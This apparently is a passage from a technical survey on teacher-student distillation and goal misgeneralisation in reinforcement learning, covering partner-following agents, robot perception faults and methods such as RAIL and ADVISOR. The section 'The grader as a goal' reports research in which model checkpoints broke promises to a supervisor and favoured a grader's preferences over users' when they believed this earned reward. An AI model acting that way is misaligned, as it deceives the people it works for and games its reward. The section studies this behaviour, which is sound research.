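Hidden state makes regret harder to use. In Poisoned Doors, even the best student has a regret of 1 relative to the informed teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee still holds with an allowance for such unavoidable regret, but their experiments used mazes that the agent could see in full.

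### A partner that knows the correct order

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a case of goal misgeneralisation that they had not designed. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes a 3D world in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that is random in each episode and that it is not told. The agent earns 1 for entering the right sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. It may go round the cycle in either direction, so with five spheres a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve.

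A partner bot that has the correct order for visiting the spheres sometimes moves through the same world. The agent earns reward only for its own visits, not for following the bot, but following is an easy way to find the right spheres. The paper argues that the benefit of following depends on hidden information. If the agent could see the full state and learned a separate value for every state, the bot's movements would give it no new information.

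Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, removed the partner at random times during training. They measured how much an agent gained from its partner by

$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

where $E$ is the partner's score and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, never, or for the first half. An agent that only follows scores about 0.75, one that also remembers the route scores about 1, and one that ignores the partner scores about 0.

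Agents whose partner was always present in training could not continue without it. Agents trained with the partner randomly removed kept visiting the spheres correctly long after it had left. In a small, empty world, the agent eventually learned to find the order by trial and error, without the partner. For the main agent, the training program instead made the worlds harder as the agent improved, which kept the measure between 0.75 and 0.85, so following remained useful throughout.

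When the partner demonstrated a wrong order, the main agent followed the partner and kept to the wrong route after it had gone. Shah and colleagues paired the same agent with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent kept following and scored far below a random policy, although it could observe its negative rewards. It had learned to remember what the partner did because the partner was randomly removed during training, but it had never trained with a partner that was wrong.

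The agent's behaviour does not show whether its goal was to follow its partner or to pursue the correct order, with a false belief that partners are always right. The agent may also have lacked the skill to find the order itself, since Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it could not solve the task when the partner was absent from the start. Still, it could have avoided the spheres and scored 0, as an agent trained without a partner learned to do.

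Suppose 1% of partners in training are misleading, and that following a misleading partner always brings a penalty, while following a good one brings a penalty only 5% of the time, by accident. Each penalty multiplies the odds that the partner is misleading by 20, so the probability rises from 1% to 17% after one penalty, 80% after two and 99% after three. An ideal learner would therefore soon stop following a misleading partner, though the maze experiments suggest that a real network might need many more than 1% of partners in training to be misleading.

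Bhoopchand and colleagues suggested training with varied and noisy partners but did not test this. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) adds random noise to a knowledgeable partner's actions so that agents learn to copy selectively.

### Partners and hints for language models

No later study seems to have repeated the anti-expert test with the same kind of agent. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) placed new agents beside an expert in a different game, but the transmission measure was about zero. The agents did almost as well when they could not see the expert, so they had little reason to follow it, and the results don't show whether they would follow a misleading one.

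In the closest recent result, *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) rewarded language models for correct final answers and let them see two peers' answers during training. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 73.0% on a set of math problems, but only 5.4% when both peers were wrong. A Llama model of similar size fell from 43.2% to 13.5%. As with the spheres, the models were rewarded for being right and learned to rely on others. But a math problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas the order of the spheres was hidden. The models also received no penalties during the test that could have warned them.

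*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) proposes a more controlled test, which compares a model's behaviour after different histories with a partner to see whether its reliance on the partner changes with the evidence. It also accounts for the effort of checking, since verifying everything would defeat the purpose of having a partner.

A hint in the training prompt can have the same effect as a partner. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for answers it reached with a hint may learn to exploit hints instead of getting better at solving problems without them. For example, a hint that contains the factored expression completes the critical step for the model, whereas a suggestion to try factoring does not. The method therefore favours hints that lead to solutions the model could plausibly reach without them.

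### The grader as a goal

The reward for a language model often comes from a grader, which may run hidden tests or compare the answer with a reference solution. When the grader is right, "do the task" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour. When it is wrong, the reward favours the model that follows the grader. Rare training cases therefore cannot steer a model away from following the grader, although in a game, rare levels with the coin placed away from the end can steer an agent towards the coin rather than the end of the level.

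Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

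They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% when they had described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers on harmless choices of coding style.

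We would expect this of an agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs, since it never sees the grader's hidden tests and has to act on what it thinks they reward. But the documents may have had other effects. On the earlier checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The results apply only to the coding tasks tested and to models without safety training.

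### Granting extra abilities at random

Varied training can separate two goals only in situations that the training reaches. A 2022 proposal is to let the agent reach more of these situations itself. At random times during training, it would temporarily gain an ability that it will not have in deployment, such as moving the coin, teleporting or walking through walls.

Developers hope the agent will learn which outcomes earn reward, rather than habits that usually lead to them. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned such a habit. It earned reward for collecting apples, and shields protected it from monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this. Letting the agent remove all monsters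 at once during training might also have worked, because it would have found that shields alone earn nothing.

In the tray example, suppose the robot can slide the box in front of the camera with a single action in 10% of training episodes. A robot that pursues the image would do this immediately and earn 0 instead of 0.95. Its average training reward would fall by 0.095, about 60 times the original difference between the two robots. This penalty requires computing the reward from the simulator's true state, since a camera-based reward would reinforce the trick.

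But the robot could avoid this penalty by learning never to move the box, while still stopping whenever the table looks empty. More generally, an agent might learn different habits for when it has the ability and when it does not. An ability that is too powerful causes a different problem. An agent that can always teleport to the coin has no reason to learn to walk there, so the proposal withdraws the abilities at random.

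A more ambitious version applies to agents that plan with a learned model of the world. During planning, the agent could freely change the imagined scene, and the training program would reward it if the result met the intended goal. This would require a reward that works on the model's internal representation, and a way to find the part that represents, say, the coin.

The proposal included a planned experiment but no results, and no published study seems to have tested it since. The nearest evidence comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose adversary could prevent misgeneralisation even when none of the original levels separated the two goals, as long as it could edit levels so that some did. This supports seeking out, during training, situations that separate the goals. It does not show that an agent would find them by itself or keep the intended goal once it lost its extra abilities.

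## What happens when perception degrades

A student's sensors often work worse in deployment than in training. Mud covers a lens, low sun blinds a camera, or a loose cable freezes the picture. Suppose mud on the car's camera hides every moving shadow beneath the parked van. If the lens were clean, seeing no shadow would lower the probability that a pedestrian is there from 10% to 4.5%. But the mud hides any shadow, so seeing none is not evidence either way and the probability should stay at 10%. A student trained only with clean lenses still acts as if the probability were 4.5%, even when a clean lens would have shown a shadow and raised it to 57%.

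Degraded images contain less information, so the correct belief is less certain. The student's estimate is also wrong, because it interprets these images as if they were clean. Its training does not necessarily make it more hesitant, because its teacher never had to act under uncertainty. For example, vision models distilled from a magnified view often still answered after researchers masked the evidence.

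The student therefore keeps choosing the teacher's actions, which may leave little room for error. Suppose the teacher passes the van with 10 centimetres to spare. If the student's error in judging the distance has a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the student clips the van about once in 2,300 passes. If fog raises the standard deviation to 10 centimetres, the student clips the van about once in six. With a margin of a metre, the fog would hardly matter. This is one reason Nguyen and colleagues made their driving teacher slow down at night and in heavy rain.

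Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, measured the effect of such a margin on a real robot. The robot had learned to pick up objects in simulation, partly by distillation into a policy that uses images, and Hughes raised the table by 6 millimetres for the test. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper, added only after training, it lifted the object in 63.3% and triggered a stop in 16.7%. The fault was in the geometry rather than in a sensor, but the flexible gripper helped by making the same mistakes less serious.

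A mistake can also lead to further mistakes. After a bad swerve, the car may be half in the next lane, a position it rarely reached in training. The unusual angle may make the images harder to interpret, so the next estimate is worse. On-policy training covers the mistakes a student makes with its training sensors, but a muddy camera causes different ones.

### A lost guarantee

The decodability bound of Song and colleagues limits how far a student's runs can diverge from its teacher's, both in reward and in the probability of any event, such as a collision. With a decodability error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the divergence is at most 0.2 for a student with a correct belief, so if the teacher crashes in 1% of its runs, the student crashes in at most 21%. At an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is uninformative.

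Making perception ten times worse then removes the guarantee, but the agent may still succeed because the bound also counts harmless confusions, such as whether a distant vehicle in the fog is a bus or a lorry.

The full bound also has a term for errors in the student's belief, and the mud affects both terms. It raises the average decodability error at the van from 0.085 to 0.10. The bound counts this error twice, so the bound rises by 0.03 at each step. Acting on a belief of 4.5% instead of 10% adds another 0.11. With errors this large, the bound guarantees nothing after five steps even with a clean lens, but the two increases show that misreading the muddy images can add more risk here than losing the information the mud removes.

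This is why it matters a great deal whether training simulated the fault. A student trained with muddy lenses can learn that a missing shadow means little, which removes the 0.11, although it still cannot recover the shadow.

Faults also differ in what they leave for the student to work with:

| Fault | What the student receives | What can make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings scattered around the right value | Averaging several readings |
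| Occlusion | A picture with parts of the scene hidden | Memory of earlier pictures, or another camera |
| Delay | A correct picture of a moment ago | Allowing for movement since then |
| Total loss | No usable picture | Touch and balance, or stopping |

During a 100-millisecond delay in the image, a robot walking at one metre per second moves 10 centimetres, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 1.4 metres. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) trained a two-legged robot's student on images with delays of 20 to 100 milliseconds, noise and dropouts. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) simulated missing regions that persist across frames, which a student cannot fill by averaging over a few frames.

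### Estimating the ground from the legs

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) uses no camera, so it avoids camera faults. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot to walk in simulation. A network compressed 17 privileged numbers, such as ground friction, payload and the strength of each motor, into a list of eight numbers, $z_t$. The policy received $z_t$ along with the robot's joint positions and balance. The network and the policy learned together from rewards, so $z_t$ came to represent whatever was useful for walking.

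The real robot has no access to $z_t$, so a second network learned to estimate it from the last 50 states $x$ and actions $a$, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50}, a_{t-50}, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2$$

The second network can estimate the privileged summary because a leg on ice responds to the same command differently from a leg on concrete. Its training was on-policy because the simulated robot walked using the network's estimates while the simulator supplied the true values. The deployed robot runs the same policy as in simulation, using the estimate instead of the privileged summary.

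In simulated tests somewhat harsher than the training conditions, RMA's robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with estimated $z_t$, only slightly less than the 76.2% it reached with the true $z_t$. A policy trained without any privileged input succeeded 62.4% of the time, but RMA's policy fell to 52.1% when the researchers switched off the estimates. This suggests that a policy trained to use privileged information can do worse without it than a policy that never had it.

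The comparison with the 62.4% policy does not isolate the benefit of privileged training, because that policy also lacked the half-second history. Kumar and colleagues tried training a single policy directly on the history. They report that it walked unnaturally and performed poorly, but they give no success rate.

On the real robot, the estimate changed when the feet began to slip on an oily plastic sheet, and the robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. It walked down hiking-trail stairs in 70% of trials, although it had never trained on stairs. Its failures included sudden drops on stairs, which it could not anticipate because its history contained no sign of a step until a foot reached it.

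### Combining terrain sensing with body sensing

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave a larger robot, ANYmal, a map of the terrain built from laser or camera readings. The teacher received exact heights around each foot, as well as friction and contact forces. The student received the heights with noise added to simulate faults in the map. The noise was ordinary 60% of the time. Another 30% of the time it included large offsets, like those that occur when the map drifts or the ground is soft, and the remaining 10% of the time it was strong enough to make the map useless.

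The student's belief encoder decides how much of the map to use.

1. A recurrent network, which has a memory, combines the robot's sense of its own body with the terrain features $\ell_t$ into a summary $c_t$.
2. A second network $g_a$ uses the summary to compute a gate, $\alpha_t = \sigma(g_a(c_t))$. The function $\sigma$ keeps each of the gate's numbers between 0 and 1.
3. The encoder's output is $u_t = g_b(c_t) + \alpha_t \odot \ell_t$, where $g_b$ is another network and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry.

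A gate value near 0 blocks a terrain feature, and a value near 1 lets it through. The vector $u_t$, called a belief state, is a list of numbers and not a probability distribution. The student is trained to copy the teacher's actions and, with half the weight, to reconstruct the true terrain from $u_t$.

With working sensors, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while an earlier controller without terrain sensing began to fail at 20 centimetres. The researchers then covered the sensors, which filled its terrain map with random noise. The robot bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate of the terrain and climbed both steps. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but stayed upright. It also corrected its estimate after stepping on a foam block that looked solid, and after hitting a transparent block that its sensors had missed. It completed a 2.2-kilometre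 mountain hike without falling.

The gate explains only part of this. On simulated stairs with little noise, the student's actions differed from the teacher's by an average of 0.85 with the gate and 0.96 without it. With heavy noise, the figures were 1.39 and 1.44. The gate therefore helped mainly when the map was good, and the robustness to a bad map probably came more from the memory and the simulated faults.

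Covering the sensors also closely resembled a condition in the student's training. A cliff edge hidden from the sensors is harder to handle. Miki and colleagues write that the policy assumes the ground continues, so the robot might step off and fall. They suggest that the robot could probe uncertain ground with a foot, but a teacher given the exact terrain never demonstrates this.

*Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain* (2023) applied the same kind of encoder to a two-legged robot. Neither the covered-sensor test nor the hike included a policy trained without a privileged teacher, and the earlier controller had also used privileged training.

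### A teacher that practised without its map

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student's ability to walk with a failing camera depends on its teacher's training. The teacher had an exact terrain map, but on ordinary ground the training program hid the map in about 40% of episodes, so the teacher also learned to walk by feel. While the student trained, the program corrupted its depth images in bursts of up to five seconds and hid the teacher's map at the same times, so the student learned to respond to a bad image with an action that makes sense without sight. The student also learned a gate that shuts out its terrain estimate when the image looks corrupted.

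The researchers then blocked the simulated images, covered them with large false patches or added strong noise, all more severely than in training. These are the success rates over 100 episodes for each terrain:

| Terrain | Teacher always had its map | Teacher practised without it, no gate | Teacher practised without it, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
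| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Upstairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Downstairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the difference came from the teacher's practice, and the gate added between 4 and 22 points. The zeros are surprising on ground that a blind robot can cross. Wang and colleagues do not say what this student copied during the corrupted bursts. If the program hid the map from a teacher that had never practised without it, the teacher's actions may have been meaningless, and the student would have learned them. The experiment is good evidence that the teacher's training determines how the student walks when its images fail, but it cannot show whether a policy trained without a teacher would have done better.

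The gate was less reliable with types of corruption it hadn't been trained on. It closed on 96.9% of steps with the types used in training, but on only 76.0% of steps with stripes and false reflections, which were new. With clean images, it closed by mistake less than 1% of the time.

On the real robot, the student succeeded in all 30 trials with a covered camera, half of them on stairs. Its worst results came from artificial motion blur, which blended each new image with earlier ones. With this blur, the robot succeeded on stairs in three of five trials at half a metre per second and two of five at one metre per second. A blurred image still looks like terrain, but part of it is out of date, which may make the fault harder to recognise than a covered lens.

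### Frozen pictures and black ones

Robot arms show a similar difference between outdated and missing images. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each used one camera viewing the scene and another on the robot's wrist. In simulation, the researchers either blacked out one camera's image or froze it at the start of the task.

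π0.5 and GR00T nearly always succeeded with working cameras. When the scene camera's picture was black, π0.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time and GR00T 51.6%. When it was frozen, neither exceeded 9.3%. Wrist-camera faults reduced success further, to between 12% and 13% with a black picture and at most 3.6% with a frozen one.

A frozen picture is accurate at first but becomes steadily more misleading. For the first 20 steps after the wrist camera froze, the models moved in almost the same direction as they would have with a working camera. After 50 steps, the two directions were nearly unrelated.

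The frozen picture also made the robot more dangerous. In one set of tasks, π0.5 with a frozen wrist camera displaced other objects in 42.7% of episodes and pressed on something with sustained high force in 36.0%. With a black picture, the figures were 5.3% and zero. However, when the wrist camera failed after the robot had grasped an object, a black picture caused more drops than a frozen one.

In ten trials per condition on a real robot, π0.5 succeeded every time with working cameras, nine times when the scene camera's image was black, and five times when it was frozen. It never succeeded with a faulty wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with a black image, the robot touched objects it should not have touched, which the success rate does not include. A version of the model without the robot's joint readings failed every trial with either scene-camera fault.

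Suh and colleagues don't mention using a privileged teacher to train these models, so a vision policy can evidently have this weakness without one. Training with black images restored success in some conditions, but in others it increased unintended contact with other objects or disturbance of them.

### Noise and gaps in depth images

Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, separated noise from missing data. They measured a real depth camera on a robot's wrist and found that, at the distances they simulated, its readings were off by only about 0.2 millimetres, but about a sixth of the pixels had no reading. They then reproduced each fault separately in a simulator and trained students to copy a motion planner that picks up a cube.

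The table shows how many percentage points depth images added to the success rate, compared with a student that received only colour images. Each column is for a different image network, and each figure is an average over eight training runs.

| Depth images | ResNet-18 | DINOv2 | MoGe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's noise, no gaps | +9.9 | +9.9 | +10.0 |
| 20 times the noise, no gaps | +11.0 | +7.3 | +5.6 |
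| Camera's noise and gaps | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 |

Noise did little harm, but the gaps removed nearly all the benefit of depth because students trained with them mostly stopped using it. When the researchers replaced the depth image with a blank one, students trained without gaps lost 35 to 52 points, while those trained with gaps lost only 3 to 18.

Simulating a fault in training can therefore teach a student to ignore a sensor that is still mostly right. Each depth image came with a mask that marked the missing pixels, and this mask had a large effect. When the researchers filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels and marked them as valid, most of the benefit of the depth images returned. Students trained without gaps also lost performance when gaps appeared in deployment, and some did worse than students that had only colour images.

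The colour-only students learned from the same planner, so comparing against them shows what depth contributes but not whether the planner's demonstrations caused the weakness. The simulated gaps were also random blocks that changed with every frame, whereas real gaps tend to occur on shiny or featureless surfaces.

In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), a distilled walking robot was tested with depth points removed or replaced by random ones, beyond anything simulated in training. Its success rate did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. The researchers attribute this to the robot moving more cautiously when fewer good points leave more of its map marked as uncertain. Disabling the upper front camera was also harmless on most terrain, but the robot then struggled to climb high obstacles.

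### Robots that imitate no teacher

The humanoid robot in *CAP* (2026) learned to walk from rewards, without copying a teacher. Its training still used privileged state. The critic received the exact terrain, and a network learned to reconstruct clean depth images from corrupted ones.

The researchers compared it with three other designs. One follows *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) and uses depth images without reconstructing them. Another, PIE, reconstructs the terrain. The third switches to a blind policy when the images look bad. The table gives average success rates in simulation on stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles.

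| Policy | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| CAP, without its schedule of simulated image faults | 99.6% | 89.2% |
| PIE | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| *Hiking in the Wild* | 91.3% | 47.6% |
| Switch to a blind policy | 93.6% | 20.1% |

PIE and *Hiking in the Wild* trained with the same simulated faults as CAP, so training on corrupted images was not enough by itself. The *Hiking in the Wild* policy crossed gaps 96.3% of the time with clean images and 1.7% with corrupted ones. The switching policy had trained only with ordinary sensor noise, which accounts for some of its low score. It also discarded images that still contained useful information, and its blind policy could not cross platforms, gaps or hurdles.

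On the real robot, CAP completed all 20 trials with a clear camera and 19 with a partly covered one. With the camera fully covered, it completed the five trials on stairs, where the robot can feel its way, but failed all 15 that included a platform or a gap. *Hiking in the Wild* likewise reports that a blind version of its policy fails where the robot has to place its feet precisely on small or raised surfaces.

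These failures have little to do with teachers, since no training method can let a robot know where an unseen gap begins. For this reason, CAP and PROOF both left total camera loss out of training on such terrain, so neither policy was trained for a situation where the safe response would be to stop. CAP leaves risk-aware behaviour and recovery from falls to future work.

Experiments that include a control without a teacher have so far tested other disturbances, and their results conflict. In *SAC-Loco* (2025), four-legged robots had to cope with pushes whose force they could not sense. Policies trained directly on the student's observations failed more often than distilled ones and used more power. In Song and colleagues' motor-noise tests, however, reinforcement learning without a teacher outperformed training with one at the higher noise levels.

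To measure how much a privileged teacher adds to the harm from a failing camera, researchers would have to train the same robot with and without the teacher, simulate the same faults in both training runs, then degrade the camera and compare how much performance drops. The averaging argument predicts little difference where the teacher's usual action is still safe, but a larger drop for the distilled robot where it should slow down, stop or look again, unless its teacher had practised with the same poor view.

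## Narrowing the gap between teacher and student

A robot whose teacher has practised without its map copes much better with a failing camera. Similarly, a driving teacher that ignores hidden hazards is easier to copy, as is a walking teacher trained with motor noise. LEAP and CaOPD give the student a separate training signal, for zooming and for stated confidence respectively, and leave the teacher's knowledge unchanged. In most of these cases, a designer had to work out beforehand what the student would lack, but other methods detect this during training.

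### A teacher that pays for being unpredictable

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train teacher and student at the same time and reduce the teacher's reward wherever the student cannot predict its actions. The teacher maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t, a_t) - c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

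where $c$ sets the size of the penalty. At the van, a teacher that brakes only for real pedestrians pays $0.68c$ on average, which is the part of the distillation loss that the student cannot remove. Suppose that $c$ is 1 and that creeping forward costs 0.1. Once the student has learned to creep forward too, the teacher does better by creeping forward until both can see behind the van. It now has a reason to look, although looking tells it nothing.

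The penalty steers the teacher away from situations the student could not handle, and it pulls the teacher's action in each situation towards the student's. Calculating the penalty directly would be slow because it would require rendering the student's camera image at every step. The researchers therefore train a proxy student, a small network that predicts the student's action from the teacher's inputs, and render images for only a sample of situations. The teacher, student and proxy also share the last part of the network, which turns features into actions.

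In one test, a drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher located them from exact distances, and the student used a forward-facing camera. The teacher learned to turn the camera towards the direction of flight, and its student succeeded in 46% of runs, compared with 38% for the same system without the penalty and 8% for DAgger. In another test, a robot arm had to open a drawer using a camera that the arm could block. Some teachers learned to reach for the handle from above, and others lowered the arm to keep the handle in view. Their students succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 61% without the penalty and 34% for DAgger. Much of the advantage over DAgger therefore came from the shared network rather than from the teacher's adapting.

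The drone's teachers all succeeded more than 98% of the time, so a large gap remained. The method also changes the task, because a teacher can lower its penalty by giving up reward. It penalises harmless unpredictability, such as whether to pass a pillar on the left or the right, as heavily as dangerous unpredictability. *RAIL* tested the method on a simulated runner, where the teacher's return was 963, compared with 2,187 for an ordinary teacher.

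### A representation that both can compute

*RAIL* keeps the original reward and restricts what the teacher's policy receives. Training repeats the first three of these steps:

1. The teacher acts in the simulator, which records the teacher's and the student's observations at each moment.
2. Two encoders turn these observations into lists of numbers, $z^T$ for the teacher and $z^S$ for the student. Training makes the two lists from the same moment similar and lists from different moments different.
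3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, which receives only $z^T$. The encoders stay frozen during this step.
4. In deployment, the student's encoder replaces the teacher's and the policy stays the same.

The main part of the encoders' loss for moment $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i^T \cdot z_i^S / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i^T \cdot z_j^S / \tau)}$$

where $j$ runs over the moments in a batch and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The loss is low if $z_i^T$ matches the student's list from the same moment better than all the others. Information that only the teacher has does not help with this matching, so the encoder has no reason to keep it. One further term brings matching lists closer together, and another discourages encoder updates that would change the policy's actions.

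In the task where only the teacher knows which corner of a grid holds the target, this removes the target from the teacher's representation. The teacher then has to visit the corners in turn, which the student can also do. Visiting all four from the centre of the 9-by-9 grid takes 28 steps, well within the limit of 60.

The researchers compared RAIL with other methods on this task and three more. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to find obstacles. In CollectHealth, it uses a camera to search a room for boxes. In QuarterCheetah, it controls a running robot from images with the left half missing. COSIL, one of the comparison methods, adds a term to the student's reinforcement learning for agreement with the teacher. The first three columns give success rates and the last gives the return.

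| Student's training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% | −308 |
| Student-informed teacher | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |

When students trained with the older imitation methods were given the missing information, they all matched or came close to their teachers, so the information gap explains most of these failures. The encoders also had to be frozen in the third step. When the reward could change them too, the teacher still solved Corners every time, but the student's success rate fell to 28% because the reward had trained the encoder to let private information back in.

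The last row shows how much a bad teacher can hurt a student's performance. An agent with no teacher solved both grid tasks, so RAIL improved on it only where the student had to learn from images. This improvement comes from learning to act separately from learning to see, as in *Learning by Cheating*. On QuarterCheetah, RAIL took about four hours to train, while reinforcement learning from images took seven.

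RAIL's encoders can also work for a new task in the same environment. The researchers froze the encoders, trained a new policy on the teacher's observations alone, and had the student use that policy. In a version of CollectHealth with a different kind of object to collect, this student scored 83%, almost the same as one trained from scratch with RAIL (84%).

RAIL needs the teacher's and the student's observations from the same moment throughout training, so the simulator has to render far more images than it would with a proxy student. There is no proof that the teacher will keep to behavior the student can copy, and nobody seems to have tried RAIL on a real robot.

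### Keeping the teacher one step ahead

Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, let the teacher use all its private information but keep its policy close to the student's. In each cycle, the teacher plays and improves a little by reinforcement learning, and the student copies the improved teacher. The training program then resets the teacher to the student's policy.

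Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. It is worth 2 on the left and 1 on the right, and only the teacher knows where it is. A student that copies a fully trained teacher opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average. In guided policy optimisation, the teacher and student both start by choosing at random. The larger prize produces a larger update, so the teacher's probability of opening the correct door might rise by 20 percentage points when the prize is on the left and by 10 when it is on the right. The student copies the teacher's average behaviour and now opens the left door 55% of the time. As this process repeats, the student learns to always open the left door, which earns 1 on average, the most it can earn without knowing where the prize is.

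A student can learn to gather information through the same cancellation. Suppose the right door gives a reward of 1 and the wrong door gives 0. The agent can also listen, which reveals the right door but reduces the reward by 0.1. The student usually opens a door at random, for an average reward of 0.5, but would act correctly on what it heard. Opening the right door then scores 0.5 above average, opening the wrong door 0.5 below, and listening 0.4 above. When the student averages over the two hidden states, the scores for the doors cancel and the score for listening remains.

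Li and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the reset is exact and the teacher can represent any policy, the student's updates match those of a standard form of reinforcement learning applied directly to the student. The imitation gap disappears, but the student still depends on trial and error to find good behaviour. The practical benefit is that the teacher does the noisy reinforcement learning with full information, and the student only has to copy the teacher, which is easier.

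An exact reset is too slow in practice, so the researchers let the teacher stay slightly ahead of the student. They limit the distance between the two with a penalty or by clipping the teacher's updates, and they give the student some reinforcement learning of its own. They tested this on simulated bodies, with students that received noisy readings without velocities. The clipped version generally did best, followed by the penalty version and then by a privileged critic with no teacher. A version whose student only copied the teacher did worse than the privileged critic, so the student's own reinforcement learning was important to the method's success.

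On 15 card and board games that test memory, the ranking was broadly similar, with exceptions. In a hard counting game, both versions of the method did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Letting the teacher get further ahead of the student helped in the easy version of that game but hurt in the hard one, where the student's memory network could not retain enough information to keep up. The allowed distance therefore needs tuning, since a poor choice can leave the student permanently behind the teacher.

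### Imitating only where the student can

Sometimes the teacher is a fixed program, such as a shortest-path planner, and designers can't retrain it. ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, changes when the student listens to it. For each situation the loss is

$$w \cdot \text{imitation loss} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{reinforcement learning loss}$$

To set $w$, the method adds an auxiliary actor, a second output on the student's network that learns only by imitation. If even this actor cannot reproduce the teacher's action, the student probably lacks the information to do so. The weight is

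$$w = \exp\big(-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aux}})\big)$$

For a teacher that always takes the same action in a given state, the weight on imitation equals the auxiliary actor's probability for that action, raised to the power $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, if the auxiliary actor gives the teacher's action a probability of 99%, imitation gets 96% of the weight. In Poisoned Doors, the auxiliary actor can give the right door a probability of only one third, so imitation gets about 1% of the weight and the reward gets the rest.

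Agents trained with ADVISOR learned quickly in simulated homes. The table shows how often agents reached a goal at given coordinates and how often they found an object of a given category, after a tenth of the training and at the end.

| Training | Coordinates, 10% | Coordinates, end | Object, 10% | Object, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 54.7% | 79.0% | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | 35.5% | 76.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
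| Fixed mixture of the two | 56.7% | 78.2% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 67.3% | 88.2% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR performed best throughout training on the task with coordinates. In the object search, its success rate was twice that of the other methods early on, but plain reinforcement learning finished slightly ahead, though ADVISOR's routes were a little more efficient. The fixed mixture also finished well below reinforcement learning alone, as COSIL did in the RAIL comparison, so adding some reward is not enough to make up for a misleading teacher.

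The weighting also protects against a faulty teacher. In a grid maze with lava, Weihs and colleagues made the teacher recommend random actions near the goal. ADVISOR still scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for the next best approach. In two harder variants of the maze, ADVISOR scored 0.77 and 0.80, and no other approach scored above 0.04.

ADVISOR adds only an extra output layer and one more setting to tune. But it can only choose between imitating the teacher and learning from the reward. When the student can copy almost nothing the teacher does, ADVISOR becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and the privileged information goes unused. Li and colleagues saw this on Ant, a simulated four-legged body. ADVISOR did well when the student received all the information the teacher had, but no better than ordinary reinforcement learning when it did not.

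### What to show a language model's teacher

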